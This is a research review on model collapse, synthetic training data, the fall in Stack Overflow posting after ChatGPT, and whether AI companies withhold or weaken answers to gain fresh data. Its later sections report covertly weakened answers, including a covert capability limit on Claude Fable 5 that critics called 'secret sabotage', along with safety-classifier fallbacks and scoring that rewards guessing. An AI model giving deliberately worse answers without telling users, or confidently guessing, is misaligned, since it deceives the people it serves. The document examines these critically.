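Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. The table gives each definition with an example involving a chatbot for programmers.

| What collapse means | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Average error rises sharply | A new model suddenly gets most questions wrong |
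| Average error rises at all | A model is slightly worse than one trained only on human text |
| Average error grows without limit | Every model is worse than the last, however many follow |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | A model gives almost the same answer to every question |
| Distinct kinds of material vanish or merge | A model mixes up two programming languages |
| Rare cases disappear | A model fixes common bugs but not unusual ones |
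| Made-up material appears | A model recommends functions that no library has |
| More data helps less | Doubling the training text brings a smaller gain than before |

Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported a collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that keeping the data had prevented a collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

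A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues describe early collapse as the loss of rare material and late collapse as the blending of distinct kinds. They also prove that, for bell curves, the distance between the first curve and later ones grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean. The spread also shrinks to zero, but that adds only a limited amount to the distance.

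Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error will neither jump nor grow without limit if companies keep their human data and continue to improve its quality. They are less sure how much models will gain from additional data. They do expect models to lose rare material, and this loss can be hard to notice in an average. If a model answers 99 percent of questions as well as before but fails on the remaining 1 percent, its overall score barely changes, but a programmer whose unusual bug falls in that 1 percent gets no help.

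### A small share of machine text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, define collapse by the last meaning in the table. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asks how much machine data it takes to cause it. They study a model that learns a straight-line relationship from a mixture of human and machine examples. When examples are plentiful, its error is approximately

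σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *d* is the number of inputs to the model, σ² is the random noise in the examples, *p* is the machine share of the data, and *c*² measures how far the machine examples depart from the truth. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error never falls below *p*²*c*², which approaches zero as the machine share does.

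The paper's abstract correctly states that a machine share of even 1 percent can cause a collapse in this sense, but the damage can be tiny. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, a machine share of 1 percent leaves a permanent error of 0.0001. This exceeds the error from noise only when the model has more than 10,000 examples per input. With a machine share of 10 percent, the threshold is only 100 examples per input.

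Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the prediction on networks that learned to read handwritten digits. The networks stopped improving when part of their data came from another network, and the effect disappeared only when that part was close to zero. For language, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with stories from an earlier copy of the model. Moderate amounts of machine text slowed the model's improvement as the data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but they did not run the experiment that far.

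The effect of model size depended on the number of training tokens. When GPT-2 models were trained only on machine-generated stories, those with more layers did better than those with fewer below about 10 billion tokens, but worse above about 30 billion.

### When machine text helps

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and machine text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The two main kinds of machine text both came mostly from a small model, Mistral 7B. One kind was existing web pages rephrased in a clear encyclopedic style or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

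| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web pages | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

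The best share of rephrased text in the training data was about 30 percent. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent in the smaller tests and increased with scale. Rephrased pages from an 8-billion-parameter model were more useful than those from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain.

This appears to contradict the formula in *Strong Model Collapse*, but the two papers compare machine text with different baselines. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that human examples come from the same source as the test data, so machine examples can only be worse. Kang and colleagues started from unfiltered web pages and tested on fifteen collections of English text, including Wikipedia articles. Rewriting a badly written page can make it better training data for those tests. Rewriting might have helped less if they had started from carefully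 filtered pages.

Rephrased text also takes its facts from human pages, so it can present a known fix more clearly but cannot supply one for a new library that nobody has written about. Textbook chapters, which contain more of the model's own material, did worse. The tests left out code and mathematics, so the 30 percent figure may not apply to programming. They also covered only one round of training on machine text, and small errors might add up over several rounds.

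### Whether quality declines in a straight line

For the collaboration game in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) assume for simplicity that AI quality falls linearly as more people use it, but none of the experiments supports a linear decline.

In the formula from *Strong Model Collapse*, the permanent error grows with the square of the share of machine-generated text in the training data. Raising that share from 90 to 100 percent therefore adds 19 times as much error as raising it from 0 to 10 percent. In the tests with rephrased web pages, quality improved up to a share of about 30 percent. With textbooks, the best share depends on the total amount of text the model trains on.

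Kazdan and colleagues found that the share of human answers is not enough to predict the result, even for a single task. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many mixtures of human and machine answers. The number of human answers alone explained 59 percent of the variation in loss, while their share alone explained 34 percent. Adding about 1,000 machine answers improved the model when there were 1,024 human answers or fewer. When there were more, adding machine answers almost always made it worse. Purely human answers could beat a mixture that contained ten times as many human answers.

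A welfare model could represent these results better with a quality curve that stays flat or rises before it falls, and with a separate term for the amount of human text. In the collaboration game's numerical example, replacing the straight line with a quality loss that grows with the square of AI use would raise the long-run welfare loss from 0.25 to 0.35. Quality would fall more slowly at first, so 71 percent of people, rather than half, would use AI.

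Even a well-measured curve would need two conversions to fit the game. First, researchers measure the share of training text that models wrote, whereas the game uses the share of people who work with AI, and much of what those people produce may never reach a training set. Second, researchers measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and a given increase in loss could matter a great deal to users or hardly at all.

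### Why filtering and checking change the result

Most retraining experiments put model output straight into the next training set, but companies usually filter their data first. Filtering can prevent model collapse or speed it up, depending on what it removes.

Suppose somebody filters the bell curve's samples by rejecting every value more than two standard deviations from the current mean and drawing replacements until 100 remain. If each round's samples replace the previous ones, the average variance falls to about 7 percent of its original value after ten rounds, compared with 90 percent without the filter. The filter discards unusual values as if they were errors. A company that kept only the answers its model considered most likely could lose answers about unusual bugs in the same way.

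Checking a model's answers against something outside the model can make them better training data. Suppose a model's code fixes are right 60 percent of the time, and a set of tests accepts all the correct fixes and 10 percent of the wrong ones. About 94 percent of the accepted fixes are then right, so the next model can learn from better answers than the current one usually gives. The improvement comes from running the code, which adds information the model did not have.

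*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* makes this argument formally, finding that repeated training on machine data does not cause collapse if an outside checker (a person or a better model) adds information by screening the data. The checker's quality limits how well this works. If the tests always accept a particular wrong fix, that fix can remain in the training data through every round. A checker also cannot approve a correct answer that the model never produces, so checking removes errors more reliably than it restores lost variety.

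Companies can also try to identify machine text and leave it out, which *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of the subject, calls "provenance filtering". Under the formula in *Strong Model Collapse*, if machine text makes up 20 percent of the data and a filter removes half of it, the share falls to 11 percent and the permanent error drops by about 70 percent. But Dohmatob and colleagues stress that some error remains until the share is close to zero. Giving machine text less weight during training has the same limitation, and in their model the best weight approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

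### With a fixed supply of human text

All these experiments test contamination, and the researchers decide in advance how much human text there is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with one collection of stories, add only machine text to it, and leave the effect of adding new real data in each round to future work. Kang and colleagues draw on an existing archive of web pages. None of the experiments includes people who stop posting because a chatbot has answered their questions.

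The truth also stays the same in these experiments, but the bell curve can show what happens if it changes. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 samples after 100 rounds, and the true mean then moves, as when a new library version changes the correct answer. Each later round adds 100 samples, some from people, who know the new mean, and the rest from the current model. The table shows how much of the resulting error remains after another 100 rounds.

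| Share of new samples from people | Error left |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 0 | 100% |

Without new human samples, the model never adjusts to the change in the mean. Its variance is still about 98 percent of the original, so a test on old data would show almost no decline. Keeping every old sample also slows learning when people do contribute. If people supplied half of each new batch and the company discarded the old samples, the error would halve in every round.

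A company could reduce this conflict by keeping old text for subjects that change little and giving recent human text more weight for other subjects. It would still need people to write the recent text. The experiments on keeping old data show that a model can retain most of what people have already written, but they do not measure what it fails to learn when people write less.

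## What has happened to public forums and encyclopedias since chatbots spread

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimate how much less people posted on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT came out. Six months after the release, they estimate, the site had about 25 percent fewer posts a week, counting both questions and answers, than it would have had without chatbots.

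The raw fall was larger. Weekly posts declined slowly from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then dropped to about 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. At the earlier pace of about 7,000 a year, losing 20,000 would have taken almost three years. But some of those posts would have disappeared anyway, so a before-and-after count overstates ChatGPT's effect.

### How the comparison works

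Difference-in-differences compares the change at a place affected by an event with the change over the same period at similar places that the event affected less. Suppose weekly posts fall from 60,000 to 45,000 on one forum after a chatbot appears, and from 1,000 to 950 on a comparison forum. If the first forum had kept 95 percent of its posts, as the comparison forum did, it would now have 57,000. Its actual 45,000 is 21 percent below that, and the method attributes only this 21 percent to the chatbot.

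Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used four comparison sites. Two of them, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, deal with university and research mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. The other two are programming forums for countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT: the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site. The data run from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, and the equation for site *p* in week *t* is

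log(posts) = α*ₚ* + λ*ₜ* + β · treated + error

The term α*ₚ* accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and λ*ₜ* accounts for anything that affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow then departed from the pattern the sites had shared. Because the equation uses logarithms, β is a proportional change.

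The estimate of β is −0.163, which means an average fall of 15 percent (1 − e^(−0.163)) over the first six months. The standard error is 0.058, so falls of roughly 5 to 24 percent are compatible with the data. Separate estimates for each week show a steady decline that began about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25 percent by the end of April 2023.

Questions alone fell by an estimated 10 percent, but the usual margin of error includes no fall. The evidence from these first months is therefore clearer for a drop in posts than for a drop in questions.

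### What could make the estimate wrong

The method assumes that Stack Overflow would have moved in step with the other sites if ChatGPT had not appeared. This can't be observed, but the researchers checked whether the sites had moved together before ChatGPT, and they mostly had. Starting the data in 2019 made little difference to the results. In the 2023 preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also gave each site its own long-run trend and estimated an average fall of 16 percent.

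ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too, since people in Russia and China can reach it through a VPN (a service that hides where a user is). That would make the estimate too small, so the researchers call 25 percent a lower bound. But the true effect could still be smaller than 25 percent, because anything else that drove people away from Stack Overflow alone in the same months would make the estimate too large. With only one affected site, the method cannot separate such a cause from ChatGPT's effect.

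Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a similar fall of roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks, according to a summary by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Burtch's team built its comparison from a weighted mix of other data series, known as a synthetic control.

In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers, regular ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to the site every week than otherwise similar people who did not use it regularly. Respondents were recruited mainly through Stack Overflow, so the survey probably missed many people who had stopped visiting. Early ChatGPT users may also have differed from other respondents in ways the survey did not record.

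Nobody can repeat the main comparison with later data. By 2024, good models were available in Russia and China, and chatbots had become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites could no longer stand in for forums unaffected by chatbots.

### Who stopped posting, and about what

The loss of posts would matter less to a company looking for training data if ChatGPT had displaced only beginners' questions and duplicates. To check this, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at each post's score from reader votes five weeks after it appeared. The share of questions with a negative score did not change. The share with a positive score rose slightly for a while, perhaps because people were asking about new subjects such as language models. Neither share changed for answers.

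They also divided posts by how much their authors had written before, this time without the Chinese site, which does not supply that information.

| Author's earlier posts | Estimated fall in posts |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Experienced authors cut back more on answering than on asking, possibly because answering brings less recognition when fewer people see it. First-time authors' activity fell least in this study, whereas Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop among them, and the disagreement remains unexplained. By July 2026, Amir was reporting on research that found AI had pushed expert contributors away from the site (*Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, 2026).

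Votes are a rough measure of quality because they show whether readers liked a question, not whether a model could learn from it. The people who vote may also have changed.

Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript. Across 69 languages, the more projects a language had on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the larger the decline tended to be (a correlation of −0.45). This is consistent with people switching to chatbots for the languages chatbots handle best. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, may even have increased.

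This part of the study is weaker, because the comparison sites label their posts differently and each language could be compared only with its own past. The study also measures changes in standard deviations, which favours its result because the same percentage drop counts as a larger change in a popular language, where chance variation is smaller relative to the number of posts. With 16 posts a week, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 4, so losing a quarter of the posts is a change of one standard deviation. With 10,000 posts a week, it is about 100, so losing a quarter is a change of 25 standard deviations. Popular languages also fluctuate for other reasons, which makes this difference smaller, and a separate comparison of more and less popular languages gave a similar result.

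In 2023, the pattern suggested that people would keep posting about subjects that chatbots did not yet handle well, which was good news for the programmer with a new library.

### Question counts up to 2026

The yearly figures below count only questions posted on Stack Overflow. They come from a database query that Daniel Lockyer, a developer, shared in August 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Anyone can query the database through a public tool, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer.

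| Period | Questions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 5,967 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 3,661 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 2,160 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 1,089 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 299 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 58 |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. The decline has sped up, with the yearly total falling by 41 percent in 2023, 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025. The drop that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured now looks like the beginning of a larger decline.

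Published counts of new Stack Overflow questions for the same month differ because the Data Explorer leaves out questions that have since been deleted. For December 2025, the count was 3,862 in early January (repeated in Hermes's *The Ghost Town Graph*, 2026), 3,607 in Tangermann's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow*, and 3,314 by August. For July 2026, it was 1,442 in the first reports and 1,304 a week later in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026).

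Deletion is common. In the 2022 upvote experiment, Wachs and colleagues lost about 21 percent of their intended sample because the questions had gone before the follow-up. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the table probably understates the decline. Stack Overflow (2017) spoke of more than 8,000 questions on a typical day, while the Data Explorer now shows at most 6,000 a day for that year. (A "typical day" may have meant a weekday, which would account for some of the gap.)

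Deletion also makes very recent changes hard to interpret. On the first count, July 2026 had 34 percent more questions than June. A later count for July reduced the rise to 21 percent, and June's questions had already had an extra month to be deleted. The increase did not last. According to Hermes, a blog written by an AI system, the monthly number had fallen below 1,000 by late October. The blog also says the count had been this low all year, which the Data Explorer contradicts.

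New questions are only one kind of activity. The count leaves out answers, edits and the many people who read old pages.

### Other reasons for the decline

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT was released. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to about 2014. Gergely's earlier piece in the same newsletter, *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, describes a short surge during the first months of the pandemic and a steady fall from June 2020.

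Former users most often blame strict moderation. Moderators close questions that repeat an old one or stray from the subject, which keeps the archive tidy but puts newcomers off. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49 percent were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. Gergely adds that around 2020 many developers moved to groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was easier, and that the site never adapted to people who prefer video. The archive may also have been filling up. One user quoted by Tangermann rarely needed to ask, because somebody had already asked about every common problem.

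Moderation, video and chat groups can explain why the number of questions was falling, but they cannot easily explain how far it fell after 2022. From 2020 to 2022, the number fell by about 15 percent a year. At that rate, there would have been around 820,000 questions in 2025, but there were 109,000. To explain the difference, these causes would have had to become far more damaging just as ChatGPT appeared. They also do not explain why the fall was greatest in the languages that ChatGPT handled best.

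Moderation and chatbots may also have combined to drive users away from the forum. Programmers who disliked having their questions closed had few alternatives in 2019, but a few years later they could take those questions to a chatbot. In terms of the economic models, the forum's benefit *f* was already low for many users, so even a mediocre chatbot could win them over.

Other events after mid-2023 make the later figures harder to attribute. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to that year's strike by Stack Overflow's moderators and to changes in the site's rules on AI-generated content. Both resulted from the arrival of AI, but any losses they caused would not be due to people getting answers from chatbots. And if forums lose value as people leave, the earlier losses caused some of the later ones.

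There is good evidence that chatbots reduced posting on Stack Overflow, and a reasonable estimate of by how much in the first six months. In the years since, posting has collapsed too steeply for the older causes alone to explain, but there is no comparison from which to estimate the chatbots' share of that decline.

Stack Overflow's own account fits this. In a reply to predictions of its demise, reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company said that 64 percent of developers in its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to check AI answers. The survey had 30,903 responses, and Stack Overflow (2026) found that 80 percent of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. The company has an interest in showing that the site is still useful, and reports of more advanced questions cannot make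 up for such a small total.

### The familiar questions went first

Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University examined which questions disappeared. Their working paper, described in Knowledge at Wharton, covers about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Askers tag questions by subject, and Sharma and Li called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. For example, a question about using a new library with an old database would probably count as novel.

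In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing combinations fell by 13.4 percent (about 10,700 a month), while questions on novel combinations rose by 3.9 percent (about 1,700 a month). Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 percent of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Sharma and Li call this pattern "selective substitution", in which people take routine problems to the chatbot and unfamiliar ones to other people.

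This is compatible with the finding that votes stayed the same, because a novel question is not necessarily better than a familiar one. Tags are an imperfect measure, however, since an easy problem may have an unusual combination of tags and a hard new problem may have two common ones.

If the posts that forums have lost to chatbots mostly repeat what the archives already contain, a chatbot's maker loses less useful training data than the drop in the number of posts suggests. The company would then gain little by withholding answers to routine questions.

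But novel questions have also declined sharply since 2023. The study's percentages imply that, after ChatGPT came out, people were posting roughly 45,000 of them a month. In December 2025, Stack Overflow received about 3,300 questions of every kind, so novel questions fell by more than 90 percent even if all of those were novel. Either chatbots have become good at unfamiliar problems, or people with such problems no longer expect to find help on the site. Question counts don't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different consequences for training data.

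They also don't show whether users are better off. To measure welfare, researchers would need to know how good the chatbots' answers were and what the missing pages would have been worth to later readers.

### Why Reddit held up, and why some photographers left

Burtch and colleagues also studied programming communities on Reddit and, according to Wachs and colleagues, found no drop comparable to Stack Overflow's. They link this to the stronger social ties among Reddit's users. A commentator quoted by Techzine offers a similar explanation: engineers go to Reddit for discussions with other people, but are content to get technical answers from a machine. The comparison between Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer and those whose questions it could not also found no decline in posts.

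Social ties are a plausible reason, but nobody assigned them at random, and Reddit also differs from Stack Overflow in its moderation and subjects. Reddit may have picked up some of the people who left Stack Overflow, in which case part of Stack Overflow's loss is a move from one public site to another. Companies can train on Reddit threads too, although askers there don't mark which reply solved the problem.

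For the economic models, this means a forum offers at least two benefits, answers and social contact. A chatbot competes with the answers but does little to replace the social contact. Where people come mainly for social contact, good chatbot answers need not reduce posting much, so withholding them would add little training data.

People may also stop contributing because they object to what companies do with their work. Peukert and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, where photographers share pictures for free. Wachs and colleagues report that after an AI training dataset included some of these pictures, the photographers who took them uploaded less and left the site at higher rates. They were responding to the use of their pictures for training, whether or not an image generator had taken any of their audience.

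Stack Overflow has had similar conflicts. In *Productivity gain, community strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) followed contributors' reactions to the company's announcements of AI ventures and found disputes over credit, payment, autonomy and trust. The moderators had already gone on strike, and members had vandalised content.

None of the models of answering policies includes this motive. Contributors who have left in protest will not answer the questions that a chatbot turns away, and those who remain may be less willing to help if they suspect that a chatbot sent the asker so that the reply could be collected.

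### A five-variable model of people, chatbots and an archive

PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8 percent over a year, while its total traffic rose because of crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors. But Wikipedia's editing community was already shrinking more than a decade ago, so a fall in editing since 2022 would not by itself show that chatbots caused it. One way to test for an effect is to compare language editions whose readers could easily use ChatGPT with editions whose readers could not.

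Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, instead use a model of five quantities that influence one another over time.

| Quantity | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the archive | Human contributions, and AI text that gets past moderators | Material going out of date |
| Quality of the archive | New human material | AI text that is less accurate than the archive, and age |
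| Chatbot's skill | Training on a large, good archive, and feedback from users | Training on a worse archive |
| Human skill | Studying the archive, and learning from chatbot answers | Forgetting, and skilled people leaving |
| Questions put to the chatbot | Hard tasks and unskilled users | More skilled users |

The equation for the archive is the one they later fit to Wikipedia. If *K* is its size, *H* human skill and *Q* the number of questions put to the chatbot, the archive changes each month by

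α_H · *H* + α_A · *Q* · *g* − δ · *K*

Here *g* is the share of AI text that moderators let through, and it rises with the chatbot's accuracy. The coefficients α_H and α_A set how much people and AI add, and δ is the rate at which old material drops out.

In simulations, moderate use of AI makes the archive and human skill grow faster than they would without it, but slightly lowers quality. If AI supplies most of the new text, quality and the chatbot's skill both fall. If people also learn more from the chatbot than from the archive, human skill declines too, and people then ask the chatbot even more. A chatbot that learns quickly from its users' feedback can keep improving while the archive gets worse.

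Much of this follows from the simulations' settings. The chatbot's accuracy is its skill multiplied by the quality of the archive, and the skill factor can never exceed 0.73, so AI text is always worse than the archive it joins. Nettasinghe and Zhao recommend strict moderation partly because a simulation with a stricter threshold avoids the collapse. But that simulation also has five times the rate of human contributions and a lower rate of AI ones, so it can't show the effect of moderation alone.

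The archive equation also omits the step that matters most for a data feedback loop, in which a programmer stops posting because the chatbot has already answered her question. In the model, human contributions fall only if people become less skilled.

### What the fit to Wikipedia can show

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the archive equation to monthly data from English Wikipedia for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They used new pages to represent growth of the archive, the number of editors with at least five edits in a month to represent human skill, and page views, in millions, to represent questions put to a chatbot.

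| Coefficient | March 2020 to November 2022 | December 2022 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributions (α_H) | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| AI contributions (α_A) | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Monthly loss of old material (δ) | 0.41% | 0.0001% |

They interpret this as a rise in AI-written additions and a decline in what each unit of human skill adds. Other explanations fit the data equally well. The data don't show which pages an AI wrote. In the fitted model, "AI contributions" means the part of page creation that varies with the number of readers, and Wikipedia had readers long before chatbots. Page views are also a poor proxy for chatbot use, since people who use chatbots may visit Wikipedia less.

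The loss rate also makes the human coefficient hard to compare between the two periods. For an archive of six million pages, roughly the size of English Wikipedia in 2020, a monthly loss of 0.41 percent is about 25,000 pages. Human contributions in the first period therefore have to be that much larger to produce the same net growth as they would with no loss. In the second period the loss is close to zero, so the human coefficient could be much lower even if people wrote just as much. Nettasinghe and Zhao report that using one loss rate for both periods does not change their conclusions, but they do not give the first period's human coefficient for that case.

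A fit of this kind also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's arrival from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The first period starts in March 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home, and the second covers the years after most restrictions had ended. Difference-in-differences removes such changes by using a comparison group of sites that went through them without ChatGPT, but the Wikipedia fit has no such site. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept and say it is not a causal test.

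## What companies do to get fresh data, and whether models have suffered

There is no public evidence that any AI company withholds answers so that users will post on a forum. Such a policy would be hard to spot if it were kept secret, because a programmer who gets a vague reply about a new library cannot tell whether the model lacked the answer or the company held it back. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Claude users spent weeks that spring comparing outputs to find out why Claude seemed worse. Many speculated that Anthropic had deliberately scaled it back, but comparing outputs can show only that answers have changed, not why.

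Chatbots do leave questions unanswered, or answer them less well, when the subject is dangerous or the model is unsure.

### Refusals for safety

Claude Fable 5 runs with classifiers, programs that check requests for particular subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a classifier detects one of these subjects, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, saw this happen in about 8 percent of its test tasks, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic put the figure at under 5 percent of sessions in ordinary use.

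In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, a weaker answer is a response level below 1. But Anthropic chose these subjects because of their risks, not because it lacked data on them, and the system does not refer users to a forum. A programmer with an ordinary question about a new library gets the full model. The distillation classifier does concern training data, but it keeps other companies from training on Claude's outputs and does not bring Anthropic new human posts.

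### Admitting uncertainty

A chatbot that says it doesn't know may also send a user to a forum, even if its maker didn't intend that. Models vary widely in how often they say they don't know. The table uses two tests of factual knowledge. The SimpleQA results come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The results for the harder test, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are approximate and calculated from its published scores.

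| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Many tests count only right answers, so they rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI argues that this scoring teaches models to guess. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it guesses a date and no chance if it admits it doesn't know.

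A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and no answer earns 0. A guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, so guessing pays only if

*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only help a model's score. AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. On this benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although Claude gives more right answers.

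Companies can change how often their models abstain, and Google seems to have done so within a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 88 percent of the questions it failed to get right, instead of giving a partial answer or none. The figure is 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. Between June and September, Anthropic's figure rose from 64 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 73 percent for Fable 5.1, which attempted 93 percent of all questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

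A model that abstains more can serve users better if they have somewhere else to ask. Suppose a user turns to a forum whenever the chatbot gives no full answer, and the forum is right half the time. She would get the right answer to 77 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions if she started with Gemini 4 Carbon, and 73 percent if she started with Claude Fable 5.1. Starting with Claude would be better only if the forum were right less than about 35 percent of the time.

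This kind of abstention is more precise than the silent rounds in the selective response model, where the chatbot turns away every user who asks about the new topic. A chatbot that can estimate its chance of answering correctly turns away only the users it would probably mislead. It also loses less revenue, because it keeps the users it can help.

### Telling users, or not telling them

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Taitler and Ben-Porat describe selective response as deliberately giving "inaccurate (or conservative)" answers. In their plain-language summary for the conference, they call the answers "partial or conservative". The formulas use the same response level for inaccurate, partial and conservative answers, but these affect a user very differently. The programmer loses a few seconds if the chatbot tells her that a forum would serve her better, but if it gives her a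 bad fix without warning, she may lose an afternoon or put the fix into her product.

Secretly giving worse answers would also be a poor way to get forum posts, because users in the model go to the forum based on what they know about the quality of the chatbot's answers. For example, with a sensitivity of 2 and a forum worth 0.5, suppose the company cuts the chatbot's accuracy on a new topic from 0.6 to 0.3. If users know about the cut, 60 percent of them post on the forum. If the cut is secret, 45 percent post, the same as without the cut, so the company gets no extra data until users notice. Meanwhile, the average benefit to users falls from 0.55 to 0.39.

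Anthropic tried a covert limit in June 2026, though not to protect its data supply. It wrote in the original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), that new safeguards would make the model less effective on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Unlike the other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it aimed to avoid speeding up competing developers who might lack its safety measures.

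Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Within hours of the release, researchers and developers objected that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. According to the revised system card, an Opus model now answers such requests.

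The episode suggests that a covert limit can damage trust even when it affects very few requests. A company may have reason to hide a safety limit, because attackers who can see it know when to try different wording. That reason doesn't apply to a limit meant to get people to post on a forum, since users have to know they should go there.

Even an open refusal can be dishonest. If a chatbot says it has too little information about a library when it has a reasonable guess, it misleads the user about what it can do. An honest reply would be that it has a guess that may be wrong, and that posting the question publicly might get a better answer. Many users would then ask for the guess, so a company that is honest about its reasons can withhold less than is assumed in the model. According to OpenAI's summary of its rules for its AI models, admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident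 information that may be wrong. Deliberately inaccurate answers would be hard to reconcile with that.

A company that secretly weakens its chatbot's answers could also face problems under consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include leaving out a fact that would matter to a reasonable customer. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule on misleading omissions. A programmer who paid for a company's best model and secretly got worse answers on new subjects might have a claim, depending on what the company had told her and whether she would have bought the service anyway.

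### What companies disclose about their data

Companies have less need to withhold answers if they can get fresh data in other ways. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish summaries of their training data. The table compares what OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra with what Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) discloses about Claude Opus 5.

| Source of data | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
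|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | From users who allow it or send feedback |
| Pages from the company's own crawler | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Commercial licences | "Other": broad partnerships | Yes |
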